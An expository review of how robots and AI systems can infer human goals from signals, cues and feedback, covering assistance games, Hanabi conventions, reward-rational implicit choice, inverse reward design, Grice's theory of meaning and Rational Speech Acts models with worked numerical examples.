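Applied to the buttons, the penalty can turn a weak habit into a reliable code. Suppose that by default the human presses the matching colour 60 per cent of the time, and the robot reads a press as the matching colour 60 per cent of the time. If both goals are equally likely, the players are in equilibrium when the probability of a match, x, satisfies

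ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln(0.6/0.4) + (2x − 1)/(2λ)

With λ = 1/4, the only solution is x ≈ 0.87, so the reversed code is no longer an equilibrium. With λ = 1/20, in one solution she presses the matching colour almost every time, and in another she almost never does. A weak penalty therefore doesn't remove the reversed code, and the starting point still affects which code is reached. The algorithm that Jacob and colleagues use would find the matching code, because it starts from an even split and the default pushes it towards matching.

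The new model fits human judgements well, though hardly better than other models do. In four tasks where people rated how likely a word was to carry a certain meaning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, compared with 0.95 for Rational Speech Acts, the best-known iterated model. In a larger test, models identified which of three colours a person was describing. The new model was right 83.6 per cent of the time, Rational Speech Acts 83.4 per cent and a literal listener 83.3 per cent. The new model's clear objective is a stronger reason to prefer it than these small differences.

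### Conventions in a card game

Evidence comes from the card game Hanabi, where players must read more into a move than it literally conveys. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, and the team loses a life when someone plays a card that does not fit. To give a hint, a player points out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand.

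In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often playing each card would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards she could see. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and not a 1, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. After the player rules out the copies she can see, the card could be any of eight remaining copies, three of which are playable. The literal chance of failure is therefore 5/8. If players fail less often than this on such cards, they must have learned something more from their partners' choice of hints. The convention gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

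In games between people, the gap was 26 percentage points. In simulated games between rule-based AI agents, it was slightly below zero, mainly because those agents mostly played cards they already knew were safe. People who played with AI partners had a gap of 16 points. They played cards with a literal risk of about 40 per cent with each of three AI agents, but they failed 34 per cent of the time with the agent that did not reason about intentions and as little as 14 per cent of the time with the agents that did.

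A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a positive gap. The human players came from a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so they probably rely on conventions more than casual players do.

Fukushima and colleagues also measured agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which starts from a literal interpretation and adds levels of reasoning, much as the block-building method does. First-level agents interpret past moves as if their partner had chosen them at random, and agents at each later level interpret them as if an agent one level below had made them. Over five levels the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points. Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier by the literal calculation, yet they failed less often than first-level agents. This is good evidence that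 repeated reasoning from a literal start can produce a rich code in a game far larger than the block example, but it does not show that people would arrive at the same code.

### Learning a code by playing

Two players with no focal point and no default can still find a code by trial and error, but they need to avoid both switching codes at the same time. Suppose the human presses blue to mean blue, while the robot reads blue as red. If both switch codes after the first failure, they will fail again, and they will keep failing as long as both keep switching.

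Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that two learners can avoid this if one changes rarely and the other adapts quickly. In their repeated game, the human has a new goal in each round. Unlike the robot in the original assistance game, the assistant sees the reward, so it can learn what an action means by trying a response and checking the reward.

The human uses an algorithm that plans a policy for each player based on the goals so far. She follows her half of the plan and changes it only occasionally. The assistant has a separate learner for each human action, such as one for the blue button and one for the red. Each learner tracks which responses have recently worked well. The assistant does not need to know the possible goals or the reward function.

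Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how far the players' earnings fall short of a benchmark. Because of the limit on efficient algorithms, they set the benchmark at about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Learning can still be slow, because reducing the guaranteed limit on average regret to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

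This goes much faster if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into complete policies for the assistant. When the human changes her plan, she plays a sequence that announces the change and then specifies the new policy. With four human actions, 16 possible responses and 4,096 rounds, the announcement takes six rounds and the policy eight, and the players may earn nothing in those rounds. Total regret then grows roughly with the square root of T, so reducing the average regret per round to a tenth takes only about 100 times as many rounds. No method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. It is not known whether players can match it without a codebook.

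The guarantees require the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. Suppose an opponent can choose each goal after studying how the two have played, and that there are three goals but only two human actions. Because the players choose their policies independently, there is always a goal that the assistant identifies with probability at most 1/2, and the opponent can pick that goal every time. The best fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time. People's wishes often depend on what happened earlier, though rarely in the most damaging way. The guarantees also assume that the human follows the planning algorithm, but a real user may change her habits much more often than the algorithm would.

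## Behaviour that was not meant as a message

A shared convention helps only when the human is using it. Much of what a robot sees people do at home, such as hanging up a coat or stepping round a wet floor, has nothing to do with the robot. The robot can still learn from this behaviour if it does not assume that everything people do is meant to teach it.

### A test for signals

The assistance game provides a formal way to tell signals from cues. The human's policy is π(a | s, b, θ), where a is her action, s is the state of the world, b is the robot's belief and θ is her goal. Her behaviour is a cue if the policy depends only on s and θ, and a signal if it also depends on b.

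Suppose a walker is allowed on the grass and picks each route in proportion to the probability that a literal robot, after seeing that route, would give to the grass being allowed. If the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, she crosses it with probability 3/4. If the robot already knows that the grass is allowed, either route leaves it certain, and she crosses with probability 1/2. Her policy changes with the robot's belief, so she is signalling, whereas a literal walker crosses with probability 1/2 in both cases.

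The test is whether she would have done the same unobserved. A robot in a corridor is an obstacle as well as an observer, and a woman who walks round it is only responding to its position. Her behaviour should therefore be compared with what she would do if the robot stood in the same place but learned nothing.

The test also applies to the walker's whole policy, not to a single action, because literal and pedagogic walkers act the same way when the grass is forbidden. The philosopher Paul Grice instead distinguished communication from other behaviour by what the walker intends the observer to recognise.

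Biologists cannot ask animals what they intend, so they define a signal by its evolutionary history. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* adopts a definition in which a signal is an act or structure that affects other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response also evolved. A push makes another animal move, but it isn't a signal because it doesn't depend on an evolved response.

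Fieldworkers have to identify signals from what they can observe. *Begging with a Purpose?* (2026) used film of free-ranging langurs begging for bread to record whether each monkey checked on the recipient before begging and whether it stopped as soon as it had the food. By the formal test, the checking is better evidence of a signal than the stopping, because getting the food changes the state of the world, and a hungry animal might stop for that reason alone.

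Some human behaviour is hard to classify even when we know all the facts. Suppose a woman has always put out bread first when she wants a sandwich. After a kitchen robot arrives, she notices that her habit helps it, and she keeps the habit for that reason. Her choice on any given morning doesn't depend on what the robot believes, so the formal test classifies it as a cue. But she would have dropped the habit if the robot couldn't learn from it, so a definition based on why behaviour persists would classify it as a signal. The robot can leave the question open while the habit lasts, because under either classification, putting out bread first means she wants a sandwich.

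*Emotional expression in human odour* suggests that the smell of fear is probably a by-product of the stress response, the same whether or not anyone else is present, which would make it a cue rather than a message. A sigh is harder to classify because people can also sigh on purpose. Suppose someone facing a pile of dishes sighs on 10 per cent of evenings when alone and on 30 per cent when the robot is there. If the robot's presence only adds sighs, two thirds of the sighs it hears are for effect, but it cannot tell which ones.

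Cues can also turn into signals. In the simulations of *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, the time of an agent's return to the nest at first revealed where food was only by accident. Other agents began to react to it, and selection turned the timing into a reliable signal. A person can make the same change in a day. If a man who walks to the coffee machine at seven discovers that the robot switches it on when it hears him coming, he may start treading more heavily when he wants coffee, and a likelihood fitted to his earlier walks will then be out of date.

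### Feedback as a choice among options

Whether or not she means to inform the robot, the human could have done something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this fact to describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. It has three ingredients:

- a set of options C that she chose from, perhaps without thinking about it;
- a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for;
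- a noisily rational choice among the options, according to the reward r of that behaviour.

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum is over all options c′ in C. The grounding function is needed because pressing a button has no reward of its own, while the path the robot then follows does. If an option could lead to several paths, the formula uses their average reward. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form on the grounds that it requires the fewest additional assumptions when all we know is how far her average reward falls short of the best. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

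Write ξ for a path and ξ_R for the path the robot plans to take. The formula then covers four common cases:

- In a demonstration, the options are all the paths she could have shown, and each stands for itself. P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)).
- In a comparison, the robot offers two paths and she picks one. P(ξ₁) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))].
- In a physical correction, she pushes the robot's arm by an amount Δq. The options are all the pushes she could have given. Each stands for the planned path bent smoothly through the new position, ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, where A⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring moments. P(Δq) = exp(β r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq′)).
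- When she switches the robot off, her other option was to do nothing. Switching off stands for ξ_off, the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of the plan. P(off) = exp(β r(ξ_off)) / [exp(β r(ξ_off)) + exp(β r(ξ_R))].

Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee across a rug. Delivering the coffee is worth 4 points, and going round the rug loses 1. Crossing the rug either does no harm or loses 6 points, and the robot thinks these equally likely. With β = 1, a person who doesn't mind the robot crossing would switch it off at the edge of the rug 1.8 per cent of the time, because she would lose her coffee. A person who does mind would switch it off 88 per cent of the time. If she switches it off, the probability that the rug matters rises from 50 to 98 per cent.

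If the robot had instead shown her both routes and she had picked the longer one, the probability would have risen only to 79 per cent, because a person who didn't mind would still make that choice 27 per cent of the time. Her answer also wouldn't show whether she wants the coffee, since both routes deliver it, but a demonstration would, because she could have stayed where she was.

None of these four formulas includes the robot's belief, so by the formal test they model all this feedback as cues. Leaving the belief out matters little for a comparison, even though the person is answering a question, because the formula describes only which path she picks once asked, and an honest answer doesn't depend on what the robot already thinks. It matters more for demonstrations, because people take different paths when they are showing a task than when they are only doing it.

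The method also relies on the designer to list the options the person chose from. In a comparison, the person sees the options on the screen. In the other three cases, the designer has to guess what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to worse inferences.

### Why this kind of feedback and not another

A person who can correct the robot, switch it off or talk to it also chooses which of these to do. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it in the same way. The probability that she uses feedback of type i is proportional to exp(β₀ times the reward she can expect from it), where β₀ measures how reliably she picks the best type. The robot multiplies this by the probability of the particular correction or command she gave.

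In the rug example, suppose she could have steered the robot round the rug, for 3 points, but switched it off instead, for 0. Suppose also that each type of feedback is valued at its best use, and that β₀ = 1. If the rug were the only problem, she would switch the robot off less than 5 per cent of the time. If the robot were also dripping coffee, so that even the best correction left her 3 points worse off than stopping, she would switch it off more than 95 per cent of the time. She is therefore about 20 times as likely to switch it off if something besides the rug is wrong.

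Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated human and a robot crossing a grid with lava. When every available correction led through lava, the human usually switched the robot off. A robot that considered the unused corrections then became more confident that lava was bad. When a correction was the better choice, the human's decision not to switch the robot off showed that reaching the goal mattered to her.

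The benefit grew with β₀. But when the simulated human picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was reasoned formed badly distorted beliefs. Real users might well press the off switch because it is nearer than the robot's arm. Jeon and colleagues point out that the model can include effort, but the designer then has to know how much effort each type of feedback takes.

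### A room someone has lived in

A robot can learn about a person without seeing her act. The main example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) is Alice, who sends a new robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is fragile but still intact after she has been walking about the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

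The likelihood is now the probability of a state instead of an action. The robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended in the state s₀ that it finds:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

Suppose Alice had two equally short routes each time she crossed the room, one of them through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have survived each crossing with probability 1/2. With an even prior, if the vase is still intact, the probability that she cares about it is 2/3 after one crossing and 99.9 per cent after ten. The numbers after one crossing are the same as for the literal robot in the lawn example, although this robot has seen only the result. The robot can infer much less from a carpet, since the room would look the same whether or not she had walked on it.

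Shah and colleagues combined the inferred reward with the written one and compared the result with three alternatives in small grid worlds. One robot followed the written reward alone. The other two also had a penalty, either for any change to the room's listed features or for making some states of the room unreachable. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted:

| Task | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
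|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with two already in a basket and no written reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep a train in batteries that the written reward leaves out | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second task, the robot penalized for change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The apple and battery tasks show the advantage of inference over a penalty, because Alice wanted the robot to change something.

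In the last task, no sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal went near the vase. The robot therefore could not infer from the unbroken vase whether she cared about it, and broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started. It then considered every possible starting point, including some with routes that passed the vase, and so avoided the vase.

The robot also needs to know how long she has been there. If it overestimates the time, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she wants it unbroken, but picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that she isn't interested in apples. Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and they chose by hand which features it could take into account. Even without those limits, the method would miss anything that people value but did not bring about, such as oxygen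 in the air.

### A reward function written for somewhere else

An engineer who writes a reward function is telling the robot something, but she writes it with particular surroundings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. If the robot then comes across lava, which her function doesn't cover, and takes the function literally, it may drive straight in.

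Their robot treats the written function as evidence about the true one. Let w be the true weights on features such as grass and lava, w̃ the weights she wrote, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the feature totals the robot would collect on average in M̃ if it followed w̃. She is therefore likely to write a function if it produces behaviour in M̃ that is good by her true standards.

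M̃ contains no lava, so a weight of zero on lava and a weight of minus ten produce exactly the same behaviour there. The designer is as likely to write zero if she would hate to see the robot in lava as if she wouldn't mind, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. If M̃ had contained lava on the shortest route, a zero would have sent the robot through it, and would then be good evidence that lava was acceptable. The robot can learn what she wants from what she wrote about grass because her environment contained grass.

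The robot still has to decide how to act given its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample several sets of weights from its belief and plan for the worst of them. They tested it on maps that were 5 per cent lava, using a reward that a simulated designer had written for maps without lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each terrain, and almost as well when it had only 50 raw sensor readings. It did much worse when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier whose only labels were grass, dirt and target. Planning for the worst also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold, just as carefully.

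*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats each function as an observation of the same true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find a single function that works in all of them.

### Rooms arranged to be understood

Alice did not leave her vase intact for the robot's benefit, but people do sometimes arrange rooms to help a stranger. For example, a host might leave a key on a table beside an open book for a guest to find. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) tested whether people design and interpret rooms this way.

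Their game takes place on a grid with fruit behind locked doors. Each door has its own key, but the keys look identical. A designer who knows which key opens which door puts the keys on trays around the room, and a user then has to work out which key fits each door. Both players know that the user wants fruit, so the hidden fact is how the keys match the doors, not the person's goal as in the assistance game.

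The literal designer in the model puts each key where there is a short walk from the start to the tray and then to the right door. The literal user assumes that a key probably opens a door close to its tray. The pragmatic designer weighs the length of the walk against how close the placement would bring a literal user's belief to the truth. The pragmatic user applies Bayes' rule to the pragmatic designer's choices.

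Sixty people played the designer and 50 played the user. Each participant completed ten of the 30 scenarios, which were set on ten maps. The users saw the designers' most common arrangement in each scenario and rated statements such as "key A unlocks door 1" from 1 to 100.

The pragmatic model's predictions of where designers would put the keys correlated at 0.95 with their actual choices, compared with 0.32 for the literal model. For the users' ratings, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.91 respectively. The researchers chose the best-fitting parameters for every model, so the small difference for users is weak evidence by itself, but the large difference for designers is hard to explain by the choice of parameters.

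Individual rooms give clearer evidence about users. In one, the key was on a central tray, equally far from both doors, so the literal model predicted no preference. People favoured door 2, as the pragmatic model predicted, because a helpful designer would have put a key to door 1 on one of the trays to the left.

These users knew that another person had arranged the room to help them. In an ordinary house, somebody may have happened to drop a key on a tray, and a visitor has to decide whether its position means anything.

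### Weighing the two readings

A robot in the same position does not have to choose one reading. It can hold a joint belief about her goal θ and about z, which says whether she is signalling:

P(θ, z | a) ∝ P(a | θ, z) × P(θ) × P(z)

For each goal, the observer uses the literal likelihood if the person is not signalling and the pedagogic likelihood if she is. Ho and colleagues call this an uncertain pragmatic observer.

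In the lawn example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a literal walker and one who signals by the proportional rule. If the grass is allowed, a literal walker takes the pavement half the time and a signalling one a quarter of the time, which averages 3/8. If the grass is forbidden, both always take the pavement. After one trip along the pavement, the probability that the grass is allowed is (3/8)/(3/8 + 1) = 3/11, or 27 per cent. This lies between the literal robot's 33 per cent and the pragmatic robot's 20 per cent.

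The same walk also changes the robot's estimate of the probability that the walker is signalling. This starts at 50 per cent and either falls to 45 per cent after a trip along the pavement or rises to 60 per cent after a trip across the grass. Further trips across the grass leave it unchanged. Once the robot knows that the grass is allowed, a signalling walker has nothing left to teach it and chooses her route as a literal walker would, so her route no longer helps the robot tell whether she is signalling.

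Ho and colleagues ran such an observer on the demonstrations from their experiments with coloured tiles and jumpers. In both, the probability it assigned to signalling was significantly higher for people who were showing the task than for people who were only doing it. The estimated effect was modest, at 0.09 for the tiles and 0.17 for the jumpers.

People seem to make a similar judgement. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed participants a dot representing a person walking, seen from above, and asked whether the person was trying to communicate. Paths that departed further from the shortest route seemed more communicative, with a correlation of 0.80, and so did repeated movements. Adding walls that explained the odd route lowered the average rating from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7, so people were considering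 whether an ordinary goal could explain the movement, not just reacting to its shape.

People's judgement of whether behaviour was meant as a message also affects what they conclude from it. In the word-learning experiments of *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, listeners read extra meaning into a speaker's gestures and words only when the movements before the words were part of an intentional act of communication.

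Odd movements are easy to recognise as signals because people rarely make them for any other reason. In an assistance game, signals are often useful actions as well, which makes them much harder to recognise. For example, a woman who crosses the lawn to teach the robot is also taking a good route to her destination.

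## Grice's account of meaning and its probabilistic version

Paul Grice's condition for communication is stricter than the game models' test for a signal, because the speaker must also want her audience to recognise what she is trying to do. A second theory of his is about how people convey more than they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* treats the two theories separately. Only the second has a widely used probabilistic version.

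### What a speaker means

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. His example of natural meaning is a patient's spots meaning measles. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. His example of nonnatural meaning is three rings on the bell of a bus meaning that the bus is full. The conductor meant something by the rings but may have made a mistake, so the bus may not be full. A cue, such as an unobserved walk along the pavement, is weaker than a natural sign in Grice's sense, because it makes a goal more likely without guaranteeing it.

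Grice argues that to mean something, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in his audience and must also want the audience to recognise that intention. He reaches the second requirement by testing simpler definitions against counterexamples. In one, a man leaves somebody else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder. He intends the detective to believe that its owner is guilty, but he hasn't told the detective anything.

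For Grice, meaning something takes more than intending someone to believe it and intending them to recognize that intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions.

Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X with another man, who is being too familiar with her. Mr X would be suspicious even if he had come across the photograph by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr X will be suspicious only if he thinks the man is trying to inform him and not just doodling. Grice concludes that the man meant something by the drawing but not by the photograph. The speaker must have the intention of "inducing a belief by means of the recognition of this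 intention". She therefore intends three things:

1. that her audience should come to believe something;
2. that the audience should recognise that she intends this;
3. that the recognition should help to produce the belief.

The definition covers actions as well as words, and requests as well as information. A policeman who stops a car by waving at the driver means something in Grice's sense, because he relies on the driver understanding him. Standing in front of the car would not count, because the driver would have to stop anyway.

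Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, gives an example in which the same person could either hide her intention or make it obvious. Carol is at a party and wants John to think it is time to go home. Pretending to fall asleep works only if John doesn't realise what she is up to. Openly miming sleep, or saying "It's late", works because he recognises what she wants him to think. Although the mime looks like the pretence, it has more in common with the sentence.

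### The cooperative principle

Carol's sentence says nothing about going home, so John has to work that part out. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature, as opposed to what she says. He explains it by an assumption that people make about one another, the cooperative principle. Each expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice divides the more specific rules, or maxims, into four groups:

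- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Grice thought his rule against giving too much information might be unnecessary, because irrelevant details already break his rule about relevance. He also admitted that he found it very difficult to say what relevance is.

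He wanted to show that talking is one kind of purposeful, rational behaviour, so he found a counterpart for each group in practical work. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects her helper to hand her four, not two or six. Someone who needs sugar for a cake expects to get sugar, not salt. While she is mixing the ingredients, she doesn't expect a book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth will be useful later. She also expects her helper to make clear what he is doing and to do it reasonably quickly.

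Grice's "dull" answer to why we should expect other people to cooperate is that they learn to do so in childhood and would find it hard to stop. He would have preferred to show that cooperation is reasonable for anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, but he was not sure he could.

### Working out an implicature

One of Grice's examples is a letter of reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The student's teacher writes that his English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly, and nothing else. The reader can reason as follows:

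1. The letter gives much less information than the reader needs, so on the face of it the teacher has broken the first rule of quantity.
2. He isn't refusing to cooperate, because then he needn't have written at all.
3. He isn't short of information, because the student is his own pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more.
4. So there must be something that he wants to convey but is reluctant to write down.
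5. That makes sense only if he thinks the student is no good at philosophy.
6. He knows that the reader can work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it. He has therefore implied it.

The conclusion depends on why the speaker said so little. In another example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This also gives less information than the questioner needs, but here the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know which town. A more exact answer would have broken the rule against saying things without evidence.

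Unlike the literal content of a sentence, an implicature can be withdrawn without contradiction. "Some of the students passed" usually suggests that not all did, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did." Grice requires only that the hearer could replace his intuition with an argument for the implicature, not that he consciously go through the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, people process implicatures all the time and are mostly unaware of it. For example, someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually just closes it.

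### How many layers?

Grice's definition of meaning requires people to think about one another's thoughts. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, takes the example of flashing his headlights at another driver to tell her to check hers. He doesn't expect her to have a reflex that makes her check her lights when she sees a flash. He expects her to work out why he did it. Steiner counts four layers, each containing the one before:

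1. He thinks her lights need checking, so he flashes his.
2. She knows that he is flashing them because he thinks hers need checking.
3. He knows that she will interpret the flash in this way.
4. She knows that he is flashing because he expects her to take it as a sign of what he is thinking.

Sperber gets the same number for the hearer. To understand Carol fully, John must think that she intends him to know that she intends him to believe that it is time to go home. Carol needs one layer fewer because she only has to have the outermost intention, while John has to attribute it to her. Steiner quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's guess that most people can keep track of five or six layers at best, so an adult should be able to track four.

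Children are a harder case because they communicate well long before they seem able to follow thoughts with several layers. Moore (2017), in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, cites an experiment in which ten- and eleven-year-olds did slightly better than chance at following thoughts with three layers and no better than chance with four. In another, six-year-olds could reason about beliefs about beliefs, but five-year-olds couldn't. Several psychologists also believe that children learn language by recognising what speakers intend, which they could hardly do if they needed language to think such complicated thoughts. Grice worried that his account was too sophisticated for a creature without language.

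Sperber answers that hearers often don't need the upper layers. If John trusts Carol and assumes that she knows what is on his mind, he can accept the first interpretation that seems relevant enough. If she might not know what is on his mind, he also has to ask whether she could have expected him to think of that interpretation. He needs all four layers only when she may be trying to mislead him. For example, she might want him to think that the babysitter has to leave at midnight, although she has secretly arranged for the babysitter to stay until one.

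Moore goes further and argues that an act can have the structure Grice described without the speaker having any thoughts about thoughts nested inside one another. Suppose an early human without language finds edible tubers in the ground, and a companion some way off has the digging stick. She catches his eye and points at the ground. Catching his eye is an act of address, which she intends to make him attend to her gesture and respond. The pointing is a sign, which she intends to make him look at the ground. He has to recognise both intentions, but he can do so one after the other, because neither contains the other. She deliberately shows him what she is doing, so her intention is open, as Grice requires. Moore calls such acts "minimally Gricean".

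The reply depends on a revised definition. Moore follows later philosophers in dropping the condition that recognition of the speaker's intention must help produce the effect, and instead requires that the speaker not be trying to deceive anyone about her intentions. The argument shows that simple creatures could communicate this way, but Moore doesn't claim that all human communication is so simple. The experiments on what infants and four-year-olds copy are consistent with the argument, since being addressed by an adult changed what the children learned, but they don't show how many layers the children used.

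### Rational Speech Acts

Grice's theory of conversation can be used to work out which conclusion a hearer should draw, but not how confident the hearer should be in it. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) family of models adds probabilities to this reasoning. Frank and Goodman (2012) published the first version in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) describes RSA as the most influential probabilistic approach to pragmatics.

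*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) sets out the basic model in three steps. Let w be a possible state of the world, u something the speaker could say, and P(w) the listener's prior.

The literal listener assumes only that what he hears is true:

P_Lit(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) × P(w)

Here true(u, w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false.

The speaker knows w and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to believe it:

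P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α log P_Lit(w | u))

The right-hand side equals P_Lit(w | u)^α. "Showing versus Doing" uses this formula, with the same parameter α, for someone who is showing a path to a goal, but with paths instead of utterances.

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

Grice's letter of reference shows how this works. Suppose a student is equally likely to be good or bad at philosophy. The teacher can write that the student is good at philosophy, if that is true, or that the student's English is excellent, which is true either way. He won't write that the student is bad at philosophy. The remark about English leaves a literal reader's probability that the student is good at 1/2. With α = 1, a teacher with a good student therefore gives the two sentences weights of 1 and 1/2 and mentions only the English 1/3 of the time, while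 a teacher with a bad student always mentions only the English. For a pragmatic reader who sees only the remark about English, the probability that the student is bad is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. With α = 3, it is 9/10.

The inference has the same structure as the pragmatic robot's reading of the walk along the pavement.

### A game with three objects

John Wentworth's *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) proposes that an AI system use this kind of reasoning to work out what people mean by their instructions. It illustrates the reasoning with a slightly larger game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both of them know the rules.

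If the objects are equally likely, a literal Bob has these beliefs:

| Message | Red triangle | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Round" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Red" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "Not a pipe" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Now suppose Alice chooses each message in proportion to the probability that a literal Bob would then give to her real object, which is the RSA speaker with α = 1. If she has the triangle, "red" has a weight of 1/2 and "not a pipe" a weight of 1/3. Dividing each by their total, 5/6, gives 3/5 and 2/5. The other two columns work the same way:

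| Message | Red triangle | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Round" | 0 | 0 | 6/11 |
| "Red" | 3/5 | 0 | 3/11 |
| "Not a pipe" | 2/5 | 1 | 2/11 |

The pragmatic Bob reads along the rows. If he hears "red", the probability of the triangle is

(3/5) / (3/5 + 3/11) = 11/16

or about 69 per cent. Alice could have had the circle, but then she would more often have said "round". If he hears "not a pipe", the probability of the square is

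1 / (2/5 + 1 + 2/11) = 55/87

or about 63 per cent. That message is true of all three objects and tells a literal listener nothing. It becomes informative because Alice had something better to say about the other two.

Bob becomes more confident as Alice becomes more consistent. At α = 5, he assigns a probability of 97 per cent to the triangle when he hears "red" and 89 per cent to the square when he hears "not a pipe". If Alice always picks the best message, as Wentworth assumes, she says "red" only for the triangle and "not a pipe" only for the square, so Bob is certain in both cases and another round of reasoning changes nothing.

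Alice and Bob don't face the problem of the blue and red buttons here, because the messages already have literal meanings. The only true message for the square is "not a pipe". That leaves "red" for the triangle and "round" for the circle, so only one truthful code gives each object its own message. Wentworth notes that many codes generally respect the literal meanings, and that starting from a literal listener picks out one of them.

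### Speakers who differ

In the basic model, the speaker knows the truth and the listener knows what kind of speaker she is. Goodman and Frank describe versions that relax both assumptions. A speaker who is unsure of the facts, like the person who says "somewhere in the South of France", chooses among sentences by the average of log P_Lit(w | u) over the states she thinks possible. If a sentence might be false, that average includes log 0, which is minus infinity, so she avoids the sentence.

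One experiment tested this with the sentence "some of the letters had checks inside", varying whether the speaker had opened all the letters. The speaker must have looked in all of them for the sentence to suggest that some had no check. The model correctly predicted how people's interpretations changed with what the speaker had seen.

A listener who is unsure about the speaker can form a belief about her and the world together, as the robot does when it is unsure whether a walker is signalling. If the speaker says her kettle cost a thousand dollars, she could be reporting the price or complaining about it. Kettles rarely cost that much, so the listener concludes that she is probably complaining.

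People also interpret a message differently depending on who they think sent it. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025), participants had to work out which object an ambiguous message referred to. They were more likely to take the message literally if they thought a four-year-old, rather than an adult, had sent it.

### Do listeners reason this way?

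In their 2012 experiment, Frank and Goodman showed people three objects and asked them to bet on which word a speaker would use for one of them, or which object a speaker meant by a word. A separate group bet on the object without knowing the word, to provide a prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets on words and 0.99 with the bets on objects.

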